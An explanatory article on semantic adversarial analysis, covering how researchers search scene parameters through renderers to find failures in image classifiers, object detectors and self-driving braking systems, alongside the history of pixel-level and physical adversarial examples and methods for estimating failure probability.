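# Semantic adversarial analysis: searching scenes instead of pixels for inputs that make AI systems fail

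## Scenes, renderers and the search problem

Semantic adversarial analysis is a family of methods for finding inputs on which a computer vision system fails. A program changes the description of a scene (such as a car's position, its colour or the height of the sun), a renderer turns the new description into an image, and the vision system processes that image. The methods grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a neural network gives a wrong answer. Most of that research alters individual pixels, while semantic methods alter the scene, so the failures they find occur in situations that someone could, in principle, arrange in front of a real camera. Researchers have tried these methods on image classifiers, on the perception systems of self-driving cars and, more recently, on vision-language models and robots.

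### Classifiers, detectors and pixel changes

A vision model receives an image as a list of numbers x, usually three per pixel, for the amounts of red, green and blue. A classifier F assigns that list one label, such as "car" or "teapot", from a fixed set. It typically computes a score between 0 and 1 for every label, with the scores adding up to 1, and outputs the label with the highest score. A detector outputs a labeled box around each object it finds. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) counts a box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is more than half of the total area the two cover. It counts an image as a failure if fewer than 75% of the predicted boxes match a real car (precision) or if the detector finds fewer than 75% of the cars (recall).

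The loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from the correct one. Its gradient is the list of its derivatives, one for each number that can be changed, and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the model's weights a small step against the gradient. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the image to change the image so that the loss rises. One well-known attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel value up or down by the same small amount ε, whichever direction raises the loss.

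Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, survey several such attacks and write their common goal as an optimisation problem. In its simplest form, where any wrong label will do, it reads:

minimise μ(δ) subject to F(x + δ) ≠ F(x)

Here δ is the pixel perturbation, a list with one entry for each pixel value, and μ is a norm, which measures the size of δ as a single number. The norm might be the largest change to any one pixel value, or the Euclidean length of δ. The solution is the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

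### The same problem over scenes

The semantic version puts a renderer in front of the model. The scene parameters θ are the numbers and choices that describe a scene, the semantic space Θ is the set of all scene parameters that a search may try, and the renderer R turns θ into an image R(θ). Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, then pose the problem as:

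minimise ν(π) subject to F(R(θ + π)) ≠ F(R(θ))

Here π is the change to the scene, and ν is a norm on Θ. A semantic counterexample is any set of scene parameters for which the model gives a wrong output.

For example, θ for a road scene with one car ahead could have five entries: the car's distance, sideways position, model and colour, and the time of day. A search might discover that a detector that finds a grey saloon 20 metres ahead at noon misses the same saloon when it is half a metre further left and the sun is low. The π for this change has two non-zero entries, both of which anyone can understand.

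Behind the search stands a requirement that Jain and colleagues name semantic robustness. In slightly shortened notation:

for all θ′ in Θ: if θ′ ≈ θ, then F(R(θ′)) ≈ F(R(θ))

In words, a small change to the scene must produce only a small change in the output. For a classifier, the second "≈" usually means that the label stays the same. For a detector, it can mean that the boxes stay close to where they were; changing a car's colour, for instance, should not move them. The requirement is local to a particular θ, and a single counterexample near that θ refutes it.

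Both formulas compare the model's output with its own earlier output, which can mislead. The output should change if the new scene hides the car behind a lorry, and an unchanged output is not a success if the detector missed the car to begin with. A search can avoid both problems by checking each output against the correct answer for the new scene, which it can compute from θ′.

Searching scenes is a much smaller problem than searching pixels. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia count 256^(1000×600×3) possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels, a number with about 4.3 million digits. The road scene has only five parameters. The image generator in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* has fourteen: one for the background, three for the models of up to three cars, six for their positions, and four for the image's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour.

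However, an exhaustive search takes a lot of computation even with few parameters. Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, note that a grid with N values for each of n parameters needs N^n images. With 100 values each, five parameters give ten billion images, which a machine that renders and tests a thousand a second would finish in about four months. Fourteen parameters give 10^28 images, which would take the same machine far longer than the age of the universe. So even in a small semantic space, researchers have to sample or follow gradients. A small space also excludes some failures. For example, a search over distance, position, model, colour and hour will never find a failure that rain causes.

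### Known answers, and failures in words

Working from a scene description has two practical advantages. One is that the images can be labeled automatically. A person has to draw a box around every car in a photograph, but a program that places a car in a scene can compute the box from the car's position and size. A search can therefore check thousands of rendered images without an annotator.

The label is fair only if the object remains recognisable. People may also fail to recognise a car seen from directly below or in near darkness. To test this, Jain and colleagues showed 30 online participants 15 counterexamples each. The participants named the object correctly 98% of the time, so the errors on those images, at least, were the network's.

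The other advantage is that failures can be described in plain language. A pixel perturbation of a 1000 by 600 image consists of 1.8 million numbers, which no sentence can summarise. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues stored the parameters of each failure in a table and looked for values that often occurred together. Among 500 failures of a detector, one combination appeared 13 times: a forest road, one white car with its rear to the camera, and other cars facing it. They summarised the pattern as the detector missing white cars driving away on forest roads.

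Thirteen out of 500 is weak support for such a general claim. The table holds only failures, so the count does not show whether these scenes fail more often than others. A further experiment by the same researchers supports the idea better. Sampling only in regions identified from the table produced 329 failures in 10,000 tries, against 103 with purely random sampling. But using a sequence that spreads its points evenly over the space produced 287, so most of the improvement over random sampling did not require the table.

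A description in words also helps people judge whether an error matters, since the detector can miss a car far down the road without causing a system-level failure such as a collision.

### How far apart are two scenes?

The problem Jain and colleagues pose is to find the smallest π, which requires a way to measure its size. Metres, degrees and colours have no common scale, unlike pixel values, and nothing in the scene determines how many metres of displacement equal one hour of the day. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) described this difficulty in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*. A colour value runs from 0 to 255 while a position has no limits, and they saw no obvious common threshold. They therefore relied mainly on how much the pixels of the rendered image changed, which let them compare a change of lighting with a change of material on equal terms. But this brings back the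 pixel measure, and sliding a car sideways by half its width alters a great many pixels even though most people would still call it nearly the same scene.

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues defined the distance between two pictures by hand. They add 1 if the backgrounds differ and 1 for each car model that differs, then add the Euclidean distance between the remaining ten numbers. For example, two pictures with the same background and cars but slightly different positions are 0.48 apart, while two with different backgrounds and car models are 2.0 apart. The rule keeps a collection of pictures varied, as they intended, but it is arbitrary. Exchanging one forest road for another adds as much distance as exchanging it for a tunnel, and rescaling the positions would change which scenes count as neighbours.

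For some parameters, the plus sign in θ + π has no clear meaning. One can add two metres to a distance, but there is no obvious quantity to add to "forest" to get "desert", or to "fog" to get "snow". In a footnote, Jain and colleagues doubt that a single function can capture distance over such a mixed space, and add that a good one should also approximate human perception. Any claim that a model fails after a "small" semantic change therefore depends on the choice of distance function ν.

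### Nearest failure, worst failure, share of failures

The formula for π describes a search for the nearest failure. In *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) treat this as one of two ways to optimise under the same constraints. The new input must belong to a set of allowed inputs, lie within a distance α of the original, and change the model's behaviour by at least β. Minimising α finds the nearest failure, while maximising β finds the worst failure, the allowed input with the highest loss. In the road scene, that could mean the highest loss with the car 5 to 50 metres away and at any hour from dawn to dusk. Because each parameter can have its own limits, a search for the worst failure doesn't need a common unit for metres and hours.

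Neither search tells how common failures are. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, make this objection to measures of the smallest harmful change and propose to estimate a probability. Written for scenes, it is:

P = ∫ 1{failure at θ} p(θ) dθ

The term 1{…} equals 1 where the model fails and 0 elsewhere, and p(θ) measures how likely each scene is. If all scenes in the range are equally likely, P is the share of the range where the model fails.

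Hamdi and Ghanem's pictures of a teapot show why the distance to the nearest failure and the share of views that fail can lead to different conclusions about a network's robustness. As the camera moves around the pot, a small change of angle drops the classifier InceptionV3's score for "teapot" from 100% to almost 0%. For some other objects, they found sharp drops, which they call traps, in the middle of a region where the network otherwise scores well. From a starting point beside a narrow trap, the nearest failure is very close, although the share of failing views may be tiny. They therefore look for whole regions in which a network performs reliably or fails.

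We can estimate the share of scenes that fail by drawing scenes from p, rendering them and counting the failures, but this takes many renders when failures are rare. If one scene in a million fails, a million renders yield one failure on average. Webb and colleagues break the rare event into more likely steps. They set a series of thresholds increasingly close to failure, estimate the probability of reaching each one given that the previous one was reached, and multiply these probabilities. Six steps with a probability of one in ten each give a total probability of one in a million, and none of them is a rare event on its own. Their motivating cases were handwritten digits with altered pixels and a network that steers an unmanned aircraft away from collisions, but the method works with any input distribution, including one over scene parameters.

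Engineers who test cars and aircraft divide the work a little differently. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) lists three tasks: falsification, which means finding any run that violates the system's specification; finding the most likely failure; and estimating the probability of failure. Finding the most likely failure is like finding the nearest one, but with failures ranked by probability instead of distance. A half-metre shift and a two-hour delay can then be compared by how often each occurs, provided that experts or data can supply the probabilities.

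According to *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), estimating the failure probability also produces the other two results, because it requires mapping where the failures lie. Falsification methods, by contrast, tend to settle on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out. A falsification run that finds no failures doesn't prove that none exist, although Corso and colleagues note that confidence grows with the number of samples.

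All three results depend on the range of scenes, so a failure rate is hard to interpret without it. In tests by Jain and colleagues, the classifier VGG-16 was 98.6% accurate on the unmodified images. Its accuracy fell to 83.0% with random rotations of up to 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) and to 58.2% with rotations of up to 0.75 radians (about 43 degrees).

### What makes a failure realisable

A failure is realisable if someone could produce it in the physical environment and not only in an image file. Failures caused by pixel perturbations usually are not realisable, because no ordinary event changes each pixel of a camera image by its own tiny amount. Failures found by varying scene parameters are more likely to be realisable, but this depends on how realistic the allowed parameter ranges and the renderer are.

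A search can return unrealistic scenes if a parameter's range is too wide. For example, if Θ lets a car's height above the road vary freely, the search may return a car hovering in the air. The generator of Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues prevents this with a drawing tool. For each background, a user marks the part of the road where cars may stand and sets their size at its near and far ends. Finely divided parameters can also cause problems. One of the renderers that Zeng and colleagues used takes a separate surface direction for every point of an object's image. These directions are physical parameters, but they behave much like pixels, and a search over them can dent a surface in ways that no manufacturer would.

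The renderer determines how realistic the images are. The road-scene generator pastes pictures of cars onto pictures of roads and adjusts the brightness of the result, but it does not relight the car to match its surroundings. Other renderers compute how light falls on a surface. The one in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018) models the physics of image formation, and its images are realistic enough that networks trained on photographs classify them correctly. This is a sensible minimum, since a network that misclassifies the unaltered rendering may be reacting to flaws in the rendering. But this check covers only the starting image. The search then changes the scene to raise the loss, and the loss can rise because of a badly drawn shadow instead of a real weakness in the network.

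## Why the search moved from pixels to scenes, up to 2018

Until about 2017, researchers who wanted to test the robustness of a vision model usually added noise to its input images. Szegedy and colleagues had begun this line of work in 2013, when they showed that a change too small for a person to notice could make a leading image classifier give a different label. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published the fast gradient sign method, which computes such a change in one step. The test soon took a standard form. The attacker receives an image x with correct label y and solves:

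maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss and ε is the largest perturbation that the rules allow. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty papers on defences (*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, 2018). By then, several groups had begun to ask whether such failures would persist when the camera moved, and whether more ordinary changes to an image were as harmful.

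### Stop signs on paper

In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed perturbed images, photographed them with a phone and found that they could still fool a classifier. But they took the photographs from close by and almost straight on, whereas a car's distance and angle to a stop sign change as it approaches. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the perturbations would still work under those changes.

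They photographed stop signs from a car and used three attack methods on 100 of the pictures to try to make the YOLO detector miss the sign. They allowed unusually large perturbations, up to 51 of 255 brightness levels in one method, to give the attacks a good chance. Then they printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to seeing a full-size sign from a few metres away. Their main measure was the destruction rate, the share of successful digital attacks that failed once the altered images were printed and photographed. The rate rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres for an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, and from 51% to 93% for the method of Szegedy and colleagues.

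They attribute this to the camera's fixed resolution, which makes a fine pattern blur away with distance. With coarser patterns, used against a traffic-sign classifier, one attack method worked better from further away. A perturbation therefore seems to have a distance at which it works best, and a car passes through that distance quickly. The group also fixed altered prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. They argued that a majority vote over recent frames would be enough to keep the car safe.

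The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. At 1.5 metres the detector found only 28% of the unaltered signs, so an attack had few detections to prevent. The researchers also acknowledged that their attack was largely directed at irrelevant parts of the detector's output, such as the coordinates of boxes. Most importantly, each of the three methods optimises a perturbation for a single image. Lu and colleagues ended by asking whether anyone could build an adversarial example that works under most viewing conditions. Otherwise, they wrote, adversarial examples might become "a curiosity with little practical impact".

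### One texture for many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that it was possible, at least for classifiers. Their method, expectation over transformation, puts the changes of view inside the optimisation. In slightly altered notation, it solves:

maximise over x′: E_{t∼T} [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

The original texture x is the colour pattern on an object's surface, and x′ is the altered one. T is a probability distribution over views, and each t drawn from it renders the texture with one pose, distance and lighting. P(y* | …) is the probability that the classifier assigns to a wrong label y* chosen in advance. The second term penalises visible change, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. LAB converts colours to a scale on which equal distances look roughly equally different to people.

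At each step the program renders the texture in a batch of 40 views, averages the gradient over them and adjusts the texture. The gradient is simple to compute because, once the pose and light are fixed, every pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. For objects they meant to print, the researchers let T cover every rotation, lighting from half to twice the normal level, camera noise and the printer's colour errors.

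Researchers 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with textures altered to make the classifier InceptionV3 see a rifle and an espresso, then took 100 photographs of each from various sides. The classifier labeled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs, gave another wrong label in 16% and was right in 2%. It labeled the baseball an espresso in 59%, gave another wrong label in 31% and was right in 10%. It had recognized unaltered prints of both objects every time. Two objects are a small sample, and the photographers chose the viewpoints by walking around the objects, but a simulation with 200 altered textures gave a similar result, with the intended wrong label in 83.4% of random views on average.

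The method handles scene parameters differently from semantic adversarial analysis. With the texture as a separate input to the renderer, and without the penalty, the two problems are:

expectation over transformation: choose x′ to maximise the average over θ of L(F(R(x′, θ)))

semantic search: choose θ in Θ to maximise L(F(R(x, θ)))

Expectation over transformation averages over the scene parameters and produces a strange object that somebody has to manufacture. A semantic search leaves the object unchanged and looks for a pose or lighting in which the model fails. Simulated tests by Athalye and colleagues suggest that such failures were common. The classifier recognised the ten unaltered objects in only 68.8% of random views, although the plain backgrounds may have caused some of the errors.

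A turtle that fools a classifier does not show that physical objects can fool detectors. In December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, three of the four researchers on the stop-sign study, largely answered this question, which their earlier study had raised. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), they built physical objects that fooled both YOLO and another standard detector, Faster RCNN, although they needed large perturbations. The vote over frames was a partial defence. In tests reported in *Weighted Average Precision* (2020), tracking objects from frame to frame made attacks harder, but carefully made examples still deceived the detectors reliably.

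### Turning and sliding the picture

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, gave the attacker far less freedom. It could only rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction, so it had just three numbers to choose. They tested classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs in ten categories (CIFAR10) and larger photographs in a thousand categories (ImageNet).

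They compared four ways of choosing the three numbers: one random choice, the worst of ten random choices, 200 steps along the gradient, and a grid of 775 combinations. The table gives the share of test images that each classifier still labeled correctly.

| Images | Unaltered | One random choice | Worst of ten | Gradient | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
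| CIFAR10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |

The grid column describes the worst case, because it counts an image as a failure if any of the 775 combinations fools the classifier. For most images, only a few combinations fooled it. But accuracy on CIFAR10 is already poor in the random column, which involves no attacker. Cropping does not explain the result. Engstrom and colleagues added a black border to the pictures so that no part was lost, and trained classifiers on the bordered pictures, but the grid still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

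Gradient search worked surprisingly badly on rotations and shifts. On CIFAR10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps did about as much damage as one random choice. Plots of the loss against rotation and shift show many low peaks, where a search that only climbs gets stuck. Gradient methods had dependably found strong attacks among pixel perturbations, but they became unreliable when the search moved to a few meaningful parameters. Having so few parameters also made exhaustive search practical.

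Training classifiers to withstand pixel perturbations gave them little or no protection against these transformations. On MNIST, a classifier trained this way had 1.2% accuracy against the grid, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary one. On CIFAR10, the same kind of training raised accuracy only from 2.8% to 6.0%. Training directly on the worst of ten random transformations, combined with a vote over several transformed copies of each input, raised worst-case accuracy much more, to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR10 and 56% on ImageNet.

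Newer networks still have a version of this weakness. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that a one-pixel shift significantly changed the internal representation of about 40% of test images in state-of-the-art models.

Rotating a photograph of a car, unlike rotating the car itself, doesn't show a new side of the car or move its shadow relative to the car. The search needs a renderer to make those changes.

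### Physical parameters, and why they were harder

In November 2017, Zeng and colleagues put a renderer in front of the network and compared attacks that change pixels with attacks that change the scene. With a differentiable renderer, they changed the directions an object's surface faces, the light around it and how its material reflects light. With Blender, a more realistic renderer, they changed fourteen numbers: five for lighting and three each for the object's colour, position and rotation. Blender doesn't supply derivatives, so they estimated each one by moving a parameter slightly up and down and comparing the network's outputs.

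With the differentiable renderer, attacks on pixels fooled the classifier ResNet-34 on 99.6% of 233 images. Changing surface directions worked on 88.4%, lighting on 14.2% and material on 3.4%. Surface directions behave much like pixels, which is consistent with their high success rate. Successful lighting changes altered the image nearly six times as much as successful pixel attacks did.

The results with Blender were starker. Out of 102 images, pixel attacks fooled the classifier AlexNet on 99 and ResNet-34 on all 102. Changes to the fourteen physical parameters, with the same number of steps, fooled AlexNet on 14 images and ResNet-34 on 6. One physical parameter alters many pixels together, so the attacker cannot set each pixel to the value that does most harm. Zeng and colleagues also searched for surfaces, lights and materials that would render to the same image as a pixel attack. AlexNet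 gave the resulting renders the same wrong label in only 8 cases, and in most of the others it went back to the correct label.

These low success rates are weaker evidence of robustness to scene changes than they seem. Zeng and colleagues started from the images that the networks classified with the highest confidence and penalised visible change, so their search was very unlikely to reach a large rotation or a strong shift of light. They also relied on estimated gradients, and Engstrom and colleagues' plots suggest that such a search can miss failures that a grid search would find. Zeng and colleagues themselves expected a stronger optimiser to find more failures.

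Each change had a name, so the researchers could diagnose the successful cases by applying the changes separately to see which ones mattered. In one example, rotating the object had little effect by itself, but adding the rotation to a change of colour lowered the network's score for the correct label by 26%.

### Which attacks would anyone carry out?

In the summer of 2018, Gilmer and colleagues questioned the purpose of the standard test, which papers on defences commonly justified on security grounds. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make a change that nobody could notice, but found none. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but the viewers will put up with a cropped picture. A spammer writes the whole message from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to.

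Their best-known example is the stop sign. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss one can cover it with a bag or knock it down. Either is easier than computing a subtle pattern, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, and people wear shirts with road signs printed on them. Designers of self-driving cars have to deal with all of this even if nobody attacks the cars.

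The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice, since even shifting an image by one pixel counts as a large perturbation. Many defences made models worse on ordinary images. An attacker could exploit this by submitting unaltered images and waiting for a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. When they tested the leading defence for MNIST by drawing a line across the digit at a random angle, it typically took six tries to find an error.

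Norm-bounded research has two advantages that answer part of this criticism. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the norm as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and its rules are precise, so two laboratories that use the same ε are running the same test. If ε is small enough, the correct label cannot have changed, so nobody has to inspect the altered images. A semantic search has neither advantage, because its designer chooses the parameters and has to make sure that the object remains recognisable.

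The rules also make proofs possible, because all images within ε of a given one form a simple mathematical set. By 2018, several groups had methods for verifying a network's behaviour over such a set. These proofs account for the true worst case because they cover every pattern of noise within the limit, including patterns nobody has thought of.

Computing the worst case exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general, so researchers reported the strongest attack they could find. Later attacks showed that 18 published defences were weaker than reported. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the toy problem had also not led to the general solutions researchers had hoped for. The poor results of noise-trained classifiers against rotations support this view.

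Goodfellow co-wrote that critique but dissented from part of it in the paper. He argued that an error matters for security if attackers can find it easily, repeat it and use it against many models, even if it is rare among ordinary images. How much accuracy to give up for protection then depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers using the assumed method were present at least 7.1% of the time. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) still calls imperceptible noise a huge risk.

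In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018), Dreossi and colleagues took a position between the two camps. They wanted designers to prioritize changes that arise naturally where the system operates, and errors that make the whole system violate its specification, which they illustrated with an automatic braking system. They still thought arbitrary pixel changes were worth considering where security is a concern.

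## Perception errors that make a vehicle fail, 2017 to 2018

The proposal to put system-level failures first grew out of work on emergency braking. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) asked when a neural network's wrong output makes the whole machine fail. They wanted the search to focus on missed obstacles that lead to a collision and skip harmless misses, such as when the radar has already found the obstacle.

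One argument for this is that a requirement on the whole car is easier to write down than one on the network. Nobody can state precisely which of all possible images show a car, but "stay at least two metres from any obstacle" is exact, and a program can check it. Another argument is that it avoids unnecessary work. In a 2020 version of *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi and colleagues point out that a network need not withstand pixel perturbations that never make the whole system fail. Engineers who build small devices with little computing power can spend their effort on other problems.

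The approach requires a model of how the machine moves and reacts, whereas testing the network alone requires only labelled images. The results also apply to only one machine. Failing to detect a car 40 metres away may be harmless in a vehicle with long-range radar and fatal in one without it, so engineers who reuse a network in a new vehicle have to repeat the analysis.

### The braking loop and its specification

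In the example system, a camera takes a picture of the road and a network detects whether it shows an obstacle. A controller uses this result, the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle to decide whether to brake. Braking changes the car's position, and so changes the next picture. The effect of an error therefore depends on what happens afterwards. A miss in one picture does no harm if the network detects the obstacle in the next one and there is still time to brake.

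The specification therefore has to describe a whole run. Dreossi and colleagues write it in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. These quantities are the signals, for example dist(t), the distance to the obstacle at time t. A comparison such as dist(t) ≥ 2 is either true or false at each moment. The symbols ¬ (not) and ∧ (and) combine comparisons, and the operator U (until) adds time:

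φ₁ U_[a,b] φ₂

This is true at time t if φ₂ is true at some moment between t + a and t + b, and φ₁ is true from t up to that moment. Two abbreviations cover most practical requirements. F_[a,b] φ, "eventually", means that φ is true at least once in the interval. G_[a,b] φ, "always", means that φ is true throughout it, which is the same as ¬F_[a,b] ¬φ: φ is never false. The requirement on the braking system is:

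G_[0,T] ( ‖x_ego − x_obs‖₂ ≥ 2 )

Here x_ego is the position of the car under test, x_obs is the position of the obstacle, and the double bars give the straight-line distance between them in metres. The specification requires the car to be at least 2 metres from the obstacle at every moment from the start of the run until time T. The operators can be nested. For instance, G_[0,T] ¬(near ∧ ¬F_[0,0.5] brake) requires the brakes to come on within half a second whenever an obstacle is near.

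### Which errors can matter

A complete search would have to cover every starting speed, every starting distance and every picture the camera could take. Compositional falsification first analyzes the car's motion, without rendering any pictures, to find where an error could change the outcome, and then searches for errors only there.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. It brakes at 8 m/s² from the moment the network detects the obstacle, and the specification covers the next 3 seconds.

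The analysis first assumes a perfect classifier, so the car brakes at once and stops after v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres. With the 2-metre margin, it is safe from any starting distance of 27 metres or more. From a shorter distance it violates the specification anyway, and improving the network can't help. Dreossi and colleagues write U⁺ for the set of starting conditions that are safe with perfect perception.

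The next analysis assumes a classifier that is always wrong. The car never brakes and covers 60 metres in 3 seconds, so it is safe only if it starts at least 62 metres away. From there, no error can cause a violation within the 3 seconds. The set of starting conditions that are safe even with this classifier is U⁻. The difference between the two sets is the region of uncertainty:

U_ROU = U⁺ \ U⁻

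The backslash means "in U⁺ but not in U⁻". In the illustration, the region runs from 27 metres up to, but not including, 62 metres, and the outcome depends on the network only within that region.

The upper limit depends on the length of the run. A car that starts 62 metres from the obstacle is 2 metres away from it when the 3 seconds end, and is still moving at 20 m/s. With a 5-second run, the limit would be 102 metres. If the run is too short, the method will classify dangerous errors as harmless.

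The method also assumes that constant error is the worst case. This is true in the illustration, where each further miss delays the braking, but it may be false for more complicated controllers. An obstacle that disappears and reappears could confuse a tracking program more than one it never detects, and a false alarm could make a car brake in front of a lorry.

### Sampling scenes in the region

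The program then translates the region into scene parameters. In the illustration, it would render obstacles only at 27 to 62 metres, while varying their sideways position, the brightness and anything else in Θ. It runs the network on these pictures and records the errors.

Dreossi and colleagues choose the scenes by low-discrepancy sampling. When every parameter is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Θ becomes a cube. The discrepancy of a sample is the largest difference, over all boxes inside the cube, between a box's volume and the share of the sample points that fall in it. A low discrepancy means that the points cover the cube evenly. Random points leave gaps and clusters. A regular grid covers the cube but includes few values of each parameter, only ten for a thousand points in three dimensions.

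One remedy is the Halton sequence, in which each new point tends to land in a gap left by earlier ones. The search can stop after any number of points. The nth value of the first parameter comes from writing n in binary and placing its digits in reverse order after the binary point. The numbers 1, 10, 11 and 100 become 0.1, 0.01, 0.11 and 0.001, which are 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8. The second parameter uses base 3, which gives 1/3, 2/3, 1/9 and 4/9, and the third uses base 5. The researchers also used lattice sampling, which adds a fixed step to each parameter for each new point, wrapping around from 1 to 0.

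Finally, the program returns each error to the simulation of the whole car. Suppose the network misses the obstacle at 40 metres in the illustration. The car needs 27 metres and covers the other 13 in 0.65 seconds. At ten pictures a second, the network can miss the obstacle in at most six pictures in a row without causing a violation. An error inside the region is therefore only a candidate counterexample. If the simulated run violates the specification, the search has found a system-level counterexample. If not, the program narrows the region and continues until it finds a counterexample, proves that none exists or runs out of time.

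### AlexNet and Inception-v3 in a braking system

The 2017 study applied the method to a car modelled in Simulink, a program for simulating control systems. A radar measured distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the car relied on its camera and a classifier. When the classifier recognised a vehicle, it put the braking system into a warning mode. The car started at up to 40 mph and up to 60 metres from a stationary vehicle. The experiment required only that the car avoid a collision, a weaker condition than the 2-metre rule.

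Dreossi and colleagues tested two classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, AlexNet and Inception-v3. The test pictures showed a car pasted onto a desert road and varied in the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. The researchers rendered 1,000 pictures, using lattice sampling to choose the parameter values, and interpolated between the results to map where each classifier was likely to miss the car. On 300 further random scenes, the map mispredicted AlexNet's result 8.7% of the time and Inception-v3's 17.3% of the time. It is therefore useful for choosing which scenes to test, but not accurate enough to replace running the network.

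AlexNet missed more cars than Inception-v3. It usually recognised a car in either of the two lanes but often missed one in the middle of the road, perhaps because its training data contained few such pictures. The researchers found and simulated starting conditions inside the region of uncertainty that matched this weakness. To check that the missed detections caused the failures, they repeated two of the runs with the car moved to the side, where the map predicted that AlexNet would recognise it.

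| Starting speed | Starting distance | Position of the car ahead | Smallest gap during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | middle | −24.60 m |
| 27 mph | 45 m | middle | −23.86 m |
| 27 mph | 45 m | right | 9.09 m |
| 31 mph | 56 m | middle | −24.38 m |
| 31 mph | 56 m | left | 12.41 m |

The last column is the software's score for each run, which for this specification is the smallest gap. A negative gap means a collision, because the simulated car carries on through the obstacle. Moving the other vehicle to the side, without changing the speed or distance, turned both collisions into safe stops. Three other candidates from the region, including a start at 25 mph from 45 metres, also ended safely.

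In 2018, Dreossi and colleagues used two pictures to show the difference between harmless and dangerous errors by Inception-v3. In one, the network misses a car that is too far away to be a hazard. In the other, it misses a car slightly on the wrong side of the road, close enough that the error could make the vehicle break the safe distance. Missing a nearby car can also be harmless. In the 2017 study, Inception-v3 missed a car only 4.88 metres ahead, although it recognised the car in neighbouring scenes. The error did not affect the outcome because the system uses the radar instead of the classifier at that range.

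That case also exposes a weakness of the simulated car. From 4.88 metres, it hit the obstacle at every starting speed from 4 to 40 mph, whether or not the classifier was right. At 4 mph, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 20 centimetres. At 25 mph it needs about 8 metres, so braking hard as soon as the radar found the obstacle at 30 metres should have prevented the first collision in the table. The modelled system seems to brake much too late or too gently. The study shows how a network's error can pass through a controller and cause a collision, but its collisions are weak evidence of how dangerous AlexNet's errors would be in a real car.

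### How many errors matter on real roads

Researchers have since measured how serious perception errors are in recorded traffic. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard a car would have to brake to avoid an object that its perception system missed. If the object moves at a constant speed, the formula reduces to:

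a = Δv² / (2 (R − Δv · t))

R is the distance to the object, Δv is the speed at which the car is approaching it, and t is the reaction time, which they set to 0.3 seconds. In the earlier illustration, with a stationary obstacle 40 metres ahead, the formula gives 5.9 m/s². They take the highest value over the time the object goes unnoticed. One system failed to match a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, but the required braking never exceeded a moderate 2.4 m/s².

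The measure for an object that doesn't exist is the total speed the car would lose by braking for it. One phantom object persisted for 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by 7.2 m/s, about 26 km/h, although no single moment called for hard braking. This would not be a failure under a rule that only forbids collisions.

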